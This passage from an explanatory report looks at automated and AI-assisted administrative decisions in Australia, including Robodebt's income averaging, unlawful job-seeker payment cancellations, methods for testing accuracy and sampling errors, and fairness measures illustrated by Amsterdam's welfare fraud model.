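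The March note also drops most of the earlier advice on publishing details of a system, notifying the people affected and letting an official substitute a different decision. Bills are still expected to contain transparency requirements and safeguards, but the note refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones. It also omits a passage that described the planned framework as standard legislation that individual Acts could apply, like the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014. The government still promised a legislative framework in its reply to the Senate committee that month, so the omission doesn't prove it had dropped the plan. But agencies now have less written guidance for drafting bills than they had in late 2025.

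### When the law changes and the code doesn't

Code can misstate an Act from the start, as the whole-years rule did in the passport case and income averaging did in Robodebt. The best protection is for a lawyer and a programmer to go through the Act together and record which coded rule carries out each provision. They should pause at words such as "may", "satisfied" and "reasonable", because a program can only replace these with a narrower test or leave them to a person.

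That record also has to stay accurate when the law is amended, as DEWR's penalties for job seekers show. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, people on income support can lose payments for missing appointments and other compulsory tasks. At a person's third failure in the final penalty stage, an official at the delivery agency, Services Australia, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied that they did, the official recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment. The person then had to wait four weeks and apply again.

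At first this matched section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, under which "the Secretary must" impose the penalty once the conditions were met. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may". An official then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

Nobody changed the software or the procedures around it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful from April 2022 until DEWR's Secretary paused them in July 2024. They affected 964 job seekers. After the pause, another 45 people wrongly had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section.

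Section 6A did not fix the problem, because treating the computer's decision as the Secretary's could not provide the consideration that the Act now required. Human involvement did not fix it either. Officials had considered every excuse, but none had gone on to ask whether the payment should be cancelled, so a reviewer who checked only that a person took part would have missed the problem.

The department's policy staff thought that the amendment merely reflected existing practice and that the lawyers understood how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers thought that the policy staff understood the amendment. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the systems complied with the law, and that staff who make these decisions have annual training on discretion.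 DEWR has since had a legal review of whether its decision-making matches the law, according to its *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework*.

The obvious precaution is to make one named person responsible for checking that the code reflects each amendment before the amendment takes effect. That person should be able to stop the automated step if the updated code isn't ready.

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility. By August 2025, more than three years later, the Secretary had not made one. The department had delayed it after the Robodebt royal commission to keep it consistent with the Attorney-General's work on automated decision-making. The Ombudsman did not accept this reason, since the Secretary could have made the protections and revised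 them later.

### The argument over automating discretion

Supporters of automation can point to the errors people make when applying complicated law. In a 2004 report cited by the Attorney-General's Department, the Administrative Review Council, a former advisory body, blamed errors on ambiguous and frequently amended legislation, high staff turnover and pressure of work. A computer can treat similar cases identically and ignore irrelevant facts. It can also answer almost at once, which matters to someone with no income. AI could extend these benefits to decisions with more varied facts than fixed rules can handle.

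The objection to automating a discretion is that Parliament usually grants one because it can't list every relevant circumstance in advance. A program that records only missed appointments may treat two job seekers identically, although one of them arrived three hours late and apologised. That is consistent, but it ignores a difference that the discretion was meant to let officials consider. A system trained on past decisions may also reproduce careless ones.

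Much of the disagreement is about whether the discretion exists to produce good outcomes or to guarantee that someone considers the case. If only outcomes matter, a program that reliably predicts what careful officials would decide is good enough, and may be better than a tired official following a checklist. But even a perfectly accurate program is not enough if the Act entitles a person to have her case considered. The Ombudsman's finding on the job seekers followed the second view, since it rested on the failure to consider their cases, regardless of how many of the 964 should have kept their payments.

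An agency can get much of the speed of automation by automating only favourable decisions. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of noise certificates for drones, where a computer can approve low-risk applications and leave the harder ones to an official. Approved applicants have little to complain about, though a wrong approval may still harm other people, in this case the neighbours. If an agency believes it can write down every relevant circumstance, it should ask Parliament to replace the discretion with a rule, much as aged-care law binds assessors to the IAT's result. Parliament can then debate the loss of flexibility openly.

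Generative AI makes it harder to tell whether an official has exercised a discretion at all, because a language model may draft both the recommendation and the reasons while the official keeps the power on paper. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), published by Australian Public Law, suggests that AI could be the ultimate tool for giving overworked decision-makers recommendations to rubber-stamp. In Canada, the legal blog Administrative Law Matters has raised the possibility of inquiries into a decision-maker's prompts, to establish whether they made the decision themselves. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, an official who reads the draft and agrees with it has probably gone through a mental process, however brief, while one who clicks "approve" without reading it is in much the same position as Celantano.

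Legislation can also fail to address this problem. Since February 2026, people in the United Kingdom have had the right to be informed about significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, to obtain human intervention and to contest those decisions. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences the result.

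In October 2026, the administrative law scholar Janina Boughey wrote in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many of AI's effects on work are overwhelmingly positive on their face, such as faster medical research and better captioning and translation. She also described widespread concern about "cognitive surrender", in which students who leave their assignments to language models fail to develop knowledge and critical thinking. The same could happen to officials who stop practising the judgement that an Act requires of them.

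Boughey added that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Those bodies would have to correct a badly exercised discretion, so longer queues would leave unlawful decisions in force for longer. An agency that lets officials use a model for discretionary decisions should therefore have them record, in their own words, what they considered and why they agreed with the draft, since the model's reasons alone are no evidence that anyone thought about the case.

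## Checking that results are correct

An agency can have clear legal authority for an automated decision and still get the decision wrong. To find out how often this happens, someone has to work out the right answer separately for a number of cases and compare it with the computer's result.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Robodebt, made a comparison like this in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging income differed from the manually calculated amounts, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings. The figure includes small differences as well as large ones, but DHS went ahead with the project when it should have stopped until someone had explained the result.

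### How averaging created false debts

A person's income support depends on what they earn each fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) gave DHS the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained that the system divided this total evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as income for that fortnight.

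This illustrative example uses a simplified income test, under which payments fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. A woman earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. For the other 13, she earns nothing and receives $500 a fortnight in income support. She has no earnings while on income support, so she is entitled to the full $6,500.

Averaging assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The system then calculates:

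- earnings above the threshold: $1,000 − $100 = $900
- overpayment per fortnight: $900 × 0.5 = $450
- total debt: $450 × 13 = $5,850.

Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would be $585 here. She would then owe $6,435 of the $6,500 she had received.

Suppose a man earns $1,000 in every fortnight of the year but reports no earnings in the 13 fortnights when he receives a $500 payment. He does owe $5,850. Yet the department's records for the two people are identical: $26,000 earned for the year, 13 payments of $500 and no reported earnings. No formula could distinguish the two cases without each person's pay for each fortnight.

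Averaging can miss real debts too. If someone earned $2,600 in one fortnight while on income support, did not report it, and earned nothing else that year, the average would be $100 a fortnight. The system would find no debt, although the income test would have reduced that fortnight's payment to zero.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In 2018, however, pay varied from one period to the next for about a quarter of all employees and 51 per cent of casual workers, according to *Debt by design* (Whiteford 2021). Whiteford also pointed out that governments had designed the income test to encourage part-time work. Many of the people who took up that work had the uneven earnings that averaging gets wrong. The agency told Deanna Amato, a former student, that she owed just over $3,200. When it finally asked her employers for details, it reduced the debt to $1.48.

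### Robodebt from 2014 to 2026

DHS had compared its records with the ATO's for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

Robodebt removed most of this work. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added more years. People had to go online and explain the difference themselves, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

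The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives its end as 2020, the year the government agreed to refund the debts. At first, staff ran the process manually. The online version began in July 2016, and from September DHS sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

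DHS restored a manual step before averaging in 2017, but the averaging continued. It also renamed the scheme more than once. The royal commission's report and the department's summary of it record a long series of warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
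| Mid-2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | DHS expanded the program, and a written brief on the pilot never went to its secretary |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | The minister improved some processes but kept averaging |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, emailed her concerns to the secretary | The secretary did not engage with them |
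| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS neither appealed nor stopped |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt in the Masterton court case | DHS reduced the debt to zero, which avoided a ruling, and sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
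| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not support a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

Later that November, in Amato's case, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

Totals for Robodebt differ, partly because some counts cover only people who repaid money, while others include everyone who received a debt. The royal commission reported refunds of $746 million to about 381,000 people and write-offs of $1.751 billion in all. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimated that the government had raised $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The Prime Minister referred to more than 500,000 victims.

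The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.772 billion up to 2021–22. The scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. The latest class action settlement, approved in June 2026, raised the government's costs to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). About 125,000 people will pay no tax on their compensation, and it will not count in income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

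Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, and said that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, but neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people whom Holmes had referred to it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

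A published accuracy test would have been harder to ignore than an internal one, although better testing would not have prevented dishonesty. There was little sign that anyone at DHS wanted to know how accurate its results were. The Ombudsman noted in 2017 that the department had not modelled how much it was over-recovering.

### Establishing the right answer

A reviewer checks a system's result by comparing it with a *reference decision*, which is the correct answer established independently of the system. To produce one, the reviewer first needs to know what question must be answered under the Act. For Robodebt, the question was how much a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

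It is easy to check only whether a result follows from the information an agency holds, which doesn't establish that the result is correct. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that he was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the information available to it. The $5,850 debt in the example would pass that test because the arithmetic follows correctly from the annual total, but the debt is wrong because the woman had no earnings in those fortnights.

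The public argument about Robodebt's error rate had the same flaw. About 80 per cent of the letters that DHS sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, so critics spoke of a 20 per cent error rate, which DHS denied. Neither figure measured accuracy, because many of the debts were calculated by averaging income.

A sound procedure would be:

1. Before looking at any results, write down what makes a decision correct, including the relevant provision, the date of the law that applies, the evidence that counts and any tolerance for rounding.
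2. Collect the important facts again from their source, such as the employer's payroll records, instead of copying them from the system.
3. Have two trained officers decide each case without seeing the computer's result or each other's.
4. Have a senior officer settle any disagreements, and record how often they occur.

The officers should not see the computer's result because they might just agree with it. If two careful officers reach different answers in 10 per cent of cases, the law or the guidance is probably unclear, and a measured error rate of 3 per cent for the computer means little.

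Using old decisions as the reference may save an agency money, but they include whatever mistakes officials made at the time. They are still useful for finding cases worth examining. In discretionary cases, several outcomes may be lawful, so the reviewer should mark a result wrong only if it is not one of them or if nobody considered what the Act required. Where the reference is a professional opinion, such as how much care a person needs, officers may agree with each other and still be using a poor standard. Whether the tool measures the right thing is therefore a separate question from whether the officers agree.

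### Sampling the decisions

Reference decisions take time, so an agency can make them only for a sample. It should choose that sample at random from all the system's decisions, including those nobody complained about and those in which the system took no action.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, and reviewers check 400 of them and find 12 errors, a sample error rate of 3 per cent. Another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different rate, so statisticians report a range. Here the 95 per cent interval is about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, or about 1,700 to 5,200 wrong decisions. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

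An agency deciding whether it can tolerate the errors should plan for the upper figure. Getting a narrower range means checking many more cases. With 48 errors in 1,600 decisions, the rate is still 3 per cent, but the interval shrinks to about 2.3 to 4.0 per cent, so checking four times as many cases only cuts the width by about half. The total number of decisions hardly affects the interval, so a sample of 400 is almost as informative about a million decisions as about 100,000.

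Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate were 0.75 per cent, or 750 wrong decisions in 100,000, about one in 20 samples of 400 decisions would contain no errors.

### Counting errors by type and cost

An error rate counts *false positives*, where the system wrongly flags or charges someone, together with *false negatives*, where it misses someone it should have flagged. The distinction is especially important when what the system is meant to detect is rare. Holmes wrote that the evidence before her showed that welfare fraud was minuscule.

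In a hypothetical example, an agency applies a fraud score to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have committed fraud. The score flags 90 per cent of those 1,000 and 3 per cent of the rest.

| | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,970 | 3,870 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 96,030 | 96,130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system is wrong about 3,070 people, roughly 3 per cent, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy even though 77 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet its error rate would be only 1 per cent. An agency should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately, along with the share of flags that are wrong.

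Agencies should also record how each error affects the person. Among the same number of decisions, twelve underpayments of $2 and twelve false debts of $5,850 give the same error rate. Net dollar figures can be even more misleading, because a false debt of $5,850 and a missed overpayment of $5,850 add up to zero. Useful records would include the amount of the error, its direction, how long it lasted and whether the person lost something that a later refund could not restore, such as a tenancy.

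A letter about a possible debt burdens the person who receives it, even if no debt is raised. Under a later version of Robodebt, about 48 per cent of people who received an initial letter had no debt raised against them. They still had to find evidence to respond, even though DHS could argue that it had only asked them a question.

### What an average can hide

The 12 errors in the sample might be scattered, or most of them might come from one kind of case. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions concern people who changed jobs mid-fortnight, and the system gets all of these wrong, as well as 1 per cent of the other 98,000, which is 980 decisions. The total is 2,980 errors, or about 3 per cent.

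A random sample of 400 would contain about eight people who had changed jobs, all with incorrect decisions, and about four errors among everyone else, for a total of 12 errors, the same as before. An agency that looked only at the total might decide that a 3 per cent error rate was acceptable and leave 2,000 people with no chance of a correct decision.

Reviewers should read the errors and look for anything they have in common. This works only if the sample includes the affected people. If the system decided 100,000 people's cases and always failed a particular group of 200, a random sample of 400 cases would include none of them about 45 per cent of the time.

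The usual solution is to divide the cases into types before sampling and check enough of each. For example, the agency could check decisions about 200 people who changed jobs and 200 who did not. It would probably find 200 errors in the first group and about two in the second. To estimate the overall error rate, it must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. This again gives about 3 per cent (2 per cent × 100 per cent + 98 per cent × 1 per cent). Dividing the 202 errors by the 400 cases checked would give more than 50 per cent.

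Choosing the types takes knowledge of the law and of clients' lives. For Robodebt, an obvious choice would have been people who worked for only part of the year. Frontline staff, community legal centres and past complaints are good sources of other types. The same method can show whether error rates differ between groups such as men and women, which is part of checking for fairness.

### Testing before launch and beside the old process

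Before an agency sees any test results, it should set the highest error rate it will accept and name someone who can stop the launch. Otherwise it tends to accept whatever error rate lets it meet its deadline. Robodebt's 2015 pilot covered 2,600 people in two phases, and 60 per cent did not respond, a much higher proportion than was assumed in the budget. It was reasonable to expect that most people would end up with averaged debts. Despite this serious problem, DHS started the larger program on 1 July 2015 without a proper evaluation.

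The first tests can use invented people whose correct results are easy to establish. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide suggests asking outside organisations for scenarios that test the limits of a system. It also recommends testing the system with a broad range of real users, because a confusing question can produce a wrong result even when the calculation is right. DHS did no user testing of the screens on which people responded to its first letter, and had planned to do it in 2017, after the national launch.

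Next, the agency can run the new system beside the old one. Officials keep making the real decisions, and nobody acts on the new system's results. Reviewers then make reference decisions for the cases where the two differ, since either could be wrong.

Agencies should also check some cases in which the manual and automated results agree. In Robodebt's manual program of 2015, for example, DHS already treated the ATO's figures as enough to raise a debt if a person did not respond. If DHS had compared that program's results with the online system's, they could have matched almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

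Running two processes costs money and delays any improvement from the new system, so an agency might reasonably shorten this stage for small, reversible decisions. There seems to be no good reason to skip it when a decision could create a debt or stop a payment.

### Tests for different kinds of system

A rules-based system gives the same result whenever it receives the same facts, so a single well-chosen test case can reveal a mistake. Testers should concentrate on the boundaries in the Act. For the over-18 payment, they would test an applicant the day before her 18th birthday, on the birthday, a day later and six months later. The last two tests would expose the whole-years mistake, while a random sample might contain few 18-year-olds.

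To find out whether the rule or the input caused a wrong result, testers can correct the facts and run the case again. If the result is then right, the input was at fault, and if it is still wrong, the rule is wrong. Robodebt had both problems. Its rule of averaging income was wrong, and so were some of its inputs. The system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared.

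Input errors often arise when two systems exchange data. The Ombudsman's guide recommends that agencies agree early on what terms such as "income" and "spouse" mean in each system, and let people dispute data that came from someone else. It also advises agencies that make backdated decisions to keep old versions of the rules. A 2026 decision about a 2023 payment may have to apply the law as it stood in 2023.

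A trained model needs different tests because it may do well on the examples used to train it and badly on new ones. Developers should measure its errors only on cases kept out of training. Ideally these cases are more recent than the training data, since the model will be used to make decisions about future applicants. For instance, a model trained on applications from 2020 to 2023 could be tested on those from 2025.

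Language models add the risk of invented facts. A summary might mention a medical report that is not in the file, in the same confident style as the rest. To test for both invented and missing facts, a reviewer should first read the file and list the facts that matter to the decision. She then checks every statement in the summary against the file, and checks that the summary includes every fact on her list. Someone who read only the summary could spot an odd claim but could not tell that a doctor's letter had been left out.

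The Parliament of Australia chapter reports that Jie Lu, a professor who gave evidence to the Senate committee on AI, distinguished machine-learning models that give consistent outputs from generative AI, which can produce different content from the same input. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that a generative model is reliable. If a model left out the doctor's letter in one run out of every 20, a tester who ran the file once would have a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem, and would need about 60 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Over 10,000 similar files, the model would leave out about 500 letters.

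The agency should run these tests on its own files, because a supplier's scores on general questions are weak evidence that a model can find the one relevant page in a 300-page claim. The agency should test again whenever the supplier updates the model or staff change its instructions. It would also help to put deliberate errors into some test summaries and count how many the officials catch, because decisions depend on both the model and the official using it.

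Castlepoint Systems, a software company, told the committee that language models should have no role in regulatory decisions where a mistake could harm someone, because nobody can fully trace their reasoning. A low error rate would not fully answer this objection, because the few people who received wrong decisions would still find them harder to challenge. But testing can show whether a particular use, such as finding dates in a file, is reliable enough that a quick check by an official would be sufficient.

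### Continuing to check after launch

A system that was accurate at launch can become less accurate without anyone changing it. For trained models, this is called *drift*. For example, a model might be trained on data from years when most part-time workers had one employer. As more people began working for several employers at once, the patterns the model had learned would fit new applicants less well.

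Rules-based systems can deteriorate as well, when the law changes or another agency changes its data format. The Ombudsman's guide says that agencies should test a system each time they modify it and monitor it throughout its life. If they can't fix a fault immediately, they can turn off the affected part and have trained officers decide the cases it handled.

An agency could check 400 random decisions every month. If the true error rate stayed at 3 per cent, the number of errors found would normally vary between about six and 19. A rise from 12 to 15 would therefore be no reason for concern, but 20 or more should trigger an investigation. The agency should set that threshold in advance so that nobody can raise it to excuse a bad month. The DTA's minimum of one review every 12 months for high-risk AI is much too infrequent for a system that makes thousands of decisions a week.

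Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning because staff do not have to wait for reference decisions. For example, they can see immediately if the share of applicants with several employers doubles. Such a change means only that errors may have increased, so staff still have to check the results.

If an agency investigates only the people flagged by a fraud score, it never learns about the fraud that the score missed. A model retrained on those investigations would keep flagging the same kinds of people. To avoid this, the agency can also check a small random sample of people who were not flagged, although this means bothering some people whom nobody suspects. It should start with records it already holds and contact people only if necessary.

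The Law Council of Australia asked the Senate committee for random human audits of automated decisions, particularly decisions about groups who may struggle to get legal help. This emphasis is right because wrong decisions about them are the least likely to be discovered otherwise.

### Why appeal rates are a poor measure

Appeal figures can be far from a system's true error rate, though agencies sometimes cite a low number of appeals as evidence that a system works. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent, but only 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. Successful appeals are then 0.1 per cent of all decisions and 50 per cent of appeals.

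Robodebt made it especially hard to appeal. Its notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. Some people had moved and first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Others paid because they could not find old payslips. Hardly anyone appeals when they are paid too much, so appeals also reveal very little about errors in the person's favour.

People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases than most, or better access to a lawyer. A tribunal may also set a decision aside because of evidence the agency never had.

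Appeals are much more useful for alerting an agency to errors than for measuring how common those errors are. A single ruling that a rule is wrong can apply to everyone whose case depended on that rule, even if it is the only successful appeal that year. The Department of Human Services recalculated the debts of people who had won their appeals but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

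The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officers' attention. It also recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. When the agency receives such a ruling, it should search its records for every decision that used the same rule, and suspend the rule while it finds out how many of those decisions are wrong.

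## Checking that results are fair

In July 2026 the Australian Government promised "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions without defining "fair". The word can refer to the hearing a person gets, equal treatment under discrimination law, or statistical equality, where a system's errors affect different groups about equally. A system can be fair in one sense but not another, and different people can enforce each kind of fairness.

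### A fair hearing

Lawyers call a fair hearing *procedural fairness* or natural justice. Before making a decision that directly affects someone's rights or interests, an official must normally tell that person about any significant information against them and give them a real chance to answer it. The official must also be impartial, which courts judge by whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect bias. Parliament can limit these duties, but it must do so clearly.

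A reviewer can check for fairness by tracing a few adverse decisions from start to finish. Suppose an unexplained bank deposit raised a woman's fraud score, and an official relied on the score to cancel her payment. The file should show that someone told her about the deposit before the cancellation, and that someone able to change the result considered her reply. Robodebt would have failed this test because its notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not answer it.

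In practice the person affected has to enforce the duty by asking a federal court for judicial review. The court can set the cancellation aside even if she did owe the money. The Ombudsman can investigate without a court case but can only recommend a remedy.

### Discrimination law

Four federal Acts prohibit discrimination on the grounds of race (1975), sex (1984), disability (1992) and age (2004). All four apply to federal agencies, and none exempts automated decisions.

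Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics. A fraud score that added ten points for having a disability would be an obvious example. A reviewer can look for it by reading the rules or the list of inputs, or by changing one characteristic in a test case and seeing whether the result changes.

Indirect discrimination is harder to see because the rule is the same for everyone. Suppose a program suspends the payment of anyone who doesn't answer a query online within 14 days. The rule disadvantages a blind man whose screen reader doesn't work on the website, and it is unlawful if it isn't reasonable in the circumstances. Under the sex, disability and age Acts, the agency has to prove that the rule is reasonable. A reviewer therefore needs evidence of who the rule disadvantages, what it achieves, and whether a less harmful rule, such as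 one that lets people reply by telephone, would achieve the same thing.

The Acts contain exemptions, including for much of what social security law requires, so an age limit for a pension is lawful. An agency would find it harder to rely on an exemption for a fraud score whose inputs it had chosen.

A person who thinks a system discriminated against her can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to help both sides settle but cannot decide who is right. If that fails, she can sue in the Federal Court or the Federal Circuit and Family Court, which can award compensation or order the agency to stop. This is a slow way to find a faulty system. She may not know that a score exists, and the agency holds the figures showing how it affects other people like her.

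In its January 2025 submission to the Attorney-General's Department, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed that agencies check accuracy separately for groups that a system is likely to affect disproportionately, and consult those groups before adopting the system. This would make the agency responsible for looking for discrimination, which only the agency can do early.

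### Three statistical measures and why they conflict

The discrimination Acts set no numerical limit on differences between groups, so nobody can enforce statistical equality as such. But statistics on these differences can help prove that a rule puts a group at a disadvantage. An agency can calculate them before anyone complains, for rules-based systems as well as AI.

For a system that flags people for possible overpayment, the usual formulas are:

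- selection rate = everyone flagged ÷ everyone in the group
- false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who was not overpaid
- false negative rate = overpaid people missed ÷ everyone who was overpaid
- precision = people correctly flagged ÷ everyone flagged.

A system has equal selection rates if it flags the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if its false positive and false negative rates are both the same across groups. It has equal precision if its flags are equally likely to be correct for each group.

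In a hypothetical example, a model checks two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, it correctly flags 80 per cent of the people who were overpaid and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who were not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly overpaid | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% | 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17% |
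| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Precision | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |

Both groups have grounds for complaint even though the error rates are equal. The model flags a larger share of group A than of group B for investigation, and most of the people it flags in group B have done nothing wrong.

The cause is the *base rate*, the share of each group that was truly overpaid, which is 20 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B. In any group:

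correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (share of true cases caught ÷ false positive rate) × (people overpaid ÷ people not overpaid)

The first bracket is 80 ÷ 10 = 8 for both groups. The second is 200 ÷ 800 for A and 100 ÷ 900 for B. Group A has two correct flags for every wrong one, while group B has about 0.9. If the error rates are the same and the base rates differ, precision must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct flags. Even a perfect model would have unequal selection rates, because it would flag 20 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B.

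An agency can make the two groups match on one measure, but this has drawbacks. To flag 240 people in group B, it would have to add 70. At most 20 of them could have been overpaid, so the agency would investigate at least 50 more innocent people. To match group A's precision while still catching 80 overpaid people in B, it would have to cut wrong flags in B from 90 to 40. Innocent people in A would then be more than twice as likely to be investigated as innocent people in B.

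A more accurate model can help both groups, even though the arithmetic rules out equality on every measure. If better evidence halved the false positive rate to 5 per cent in each group, precision would rise to 80 per cent in A and 64 per cent in B, and the gap would shrink from about 20 points to 16. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom's account of a trial described below, is therefore too pessimistic when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

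The base rates may also be wrong. Suppose both groups actually had 200 overpaid people, but staff had investigated everyone in A and only half of B. The agency's records would show 200 in A and 100 in B, as in the table, and a model trained on those records would rate A as riskier. The agency could detect this error only by checking a random sample of each group in the same way.

### Choosing a measure

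The best way to choose a measure is to work out who each kind of error harms. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, a wrong flag harms innocent people, so the agency should mainly compare false positive rates. If the system decides who gets help, such as a higher level of home care, the worst error is missing someone who needs it, so the false negative rate matters more. Precision is important where officials treat a flag as evidence, because a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone who receives it. Equal selection rates make sense for burdens unrelated to suspicion, such as random audits.

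An agency should choose its fairness measure, and write down its reasons, before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes its system look fair. It should still report the other measures, because a large gap in any of them needs an explanation.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tested a fraud model more thoroughly than most governments have. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications to investigate. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

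To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the *false positive share* across groups. This is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, innocent or not. In 2022 the city ran the model on about 11 months of past applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The first model did badly on the city's own measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

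| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one, but a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often right. Someone who looked only at precision would have concluded that the model was slightly too lenient with non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others were worth investigating, so this is a real case of the conflict in the worked example. Those percentages are doubtful because, as the city admitted, the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

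Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to get a wrong flag. To correct this, the data scientists *reweighted* the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In the next test, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. But the gap between them in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children.

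The city then used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

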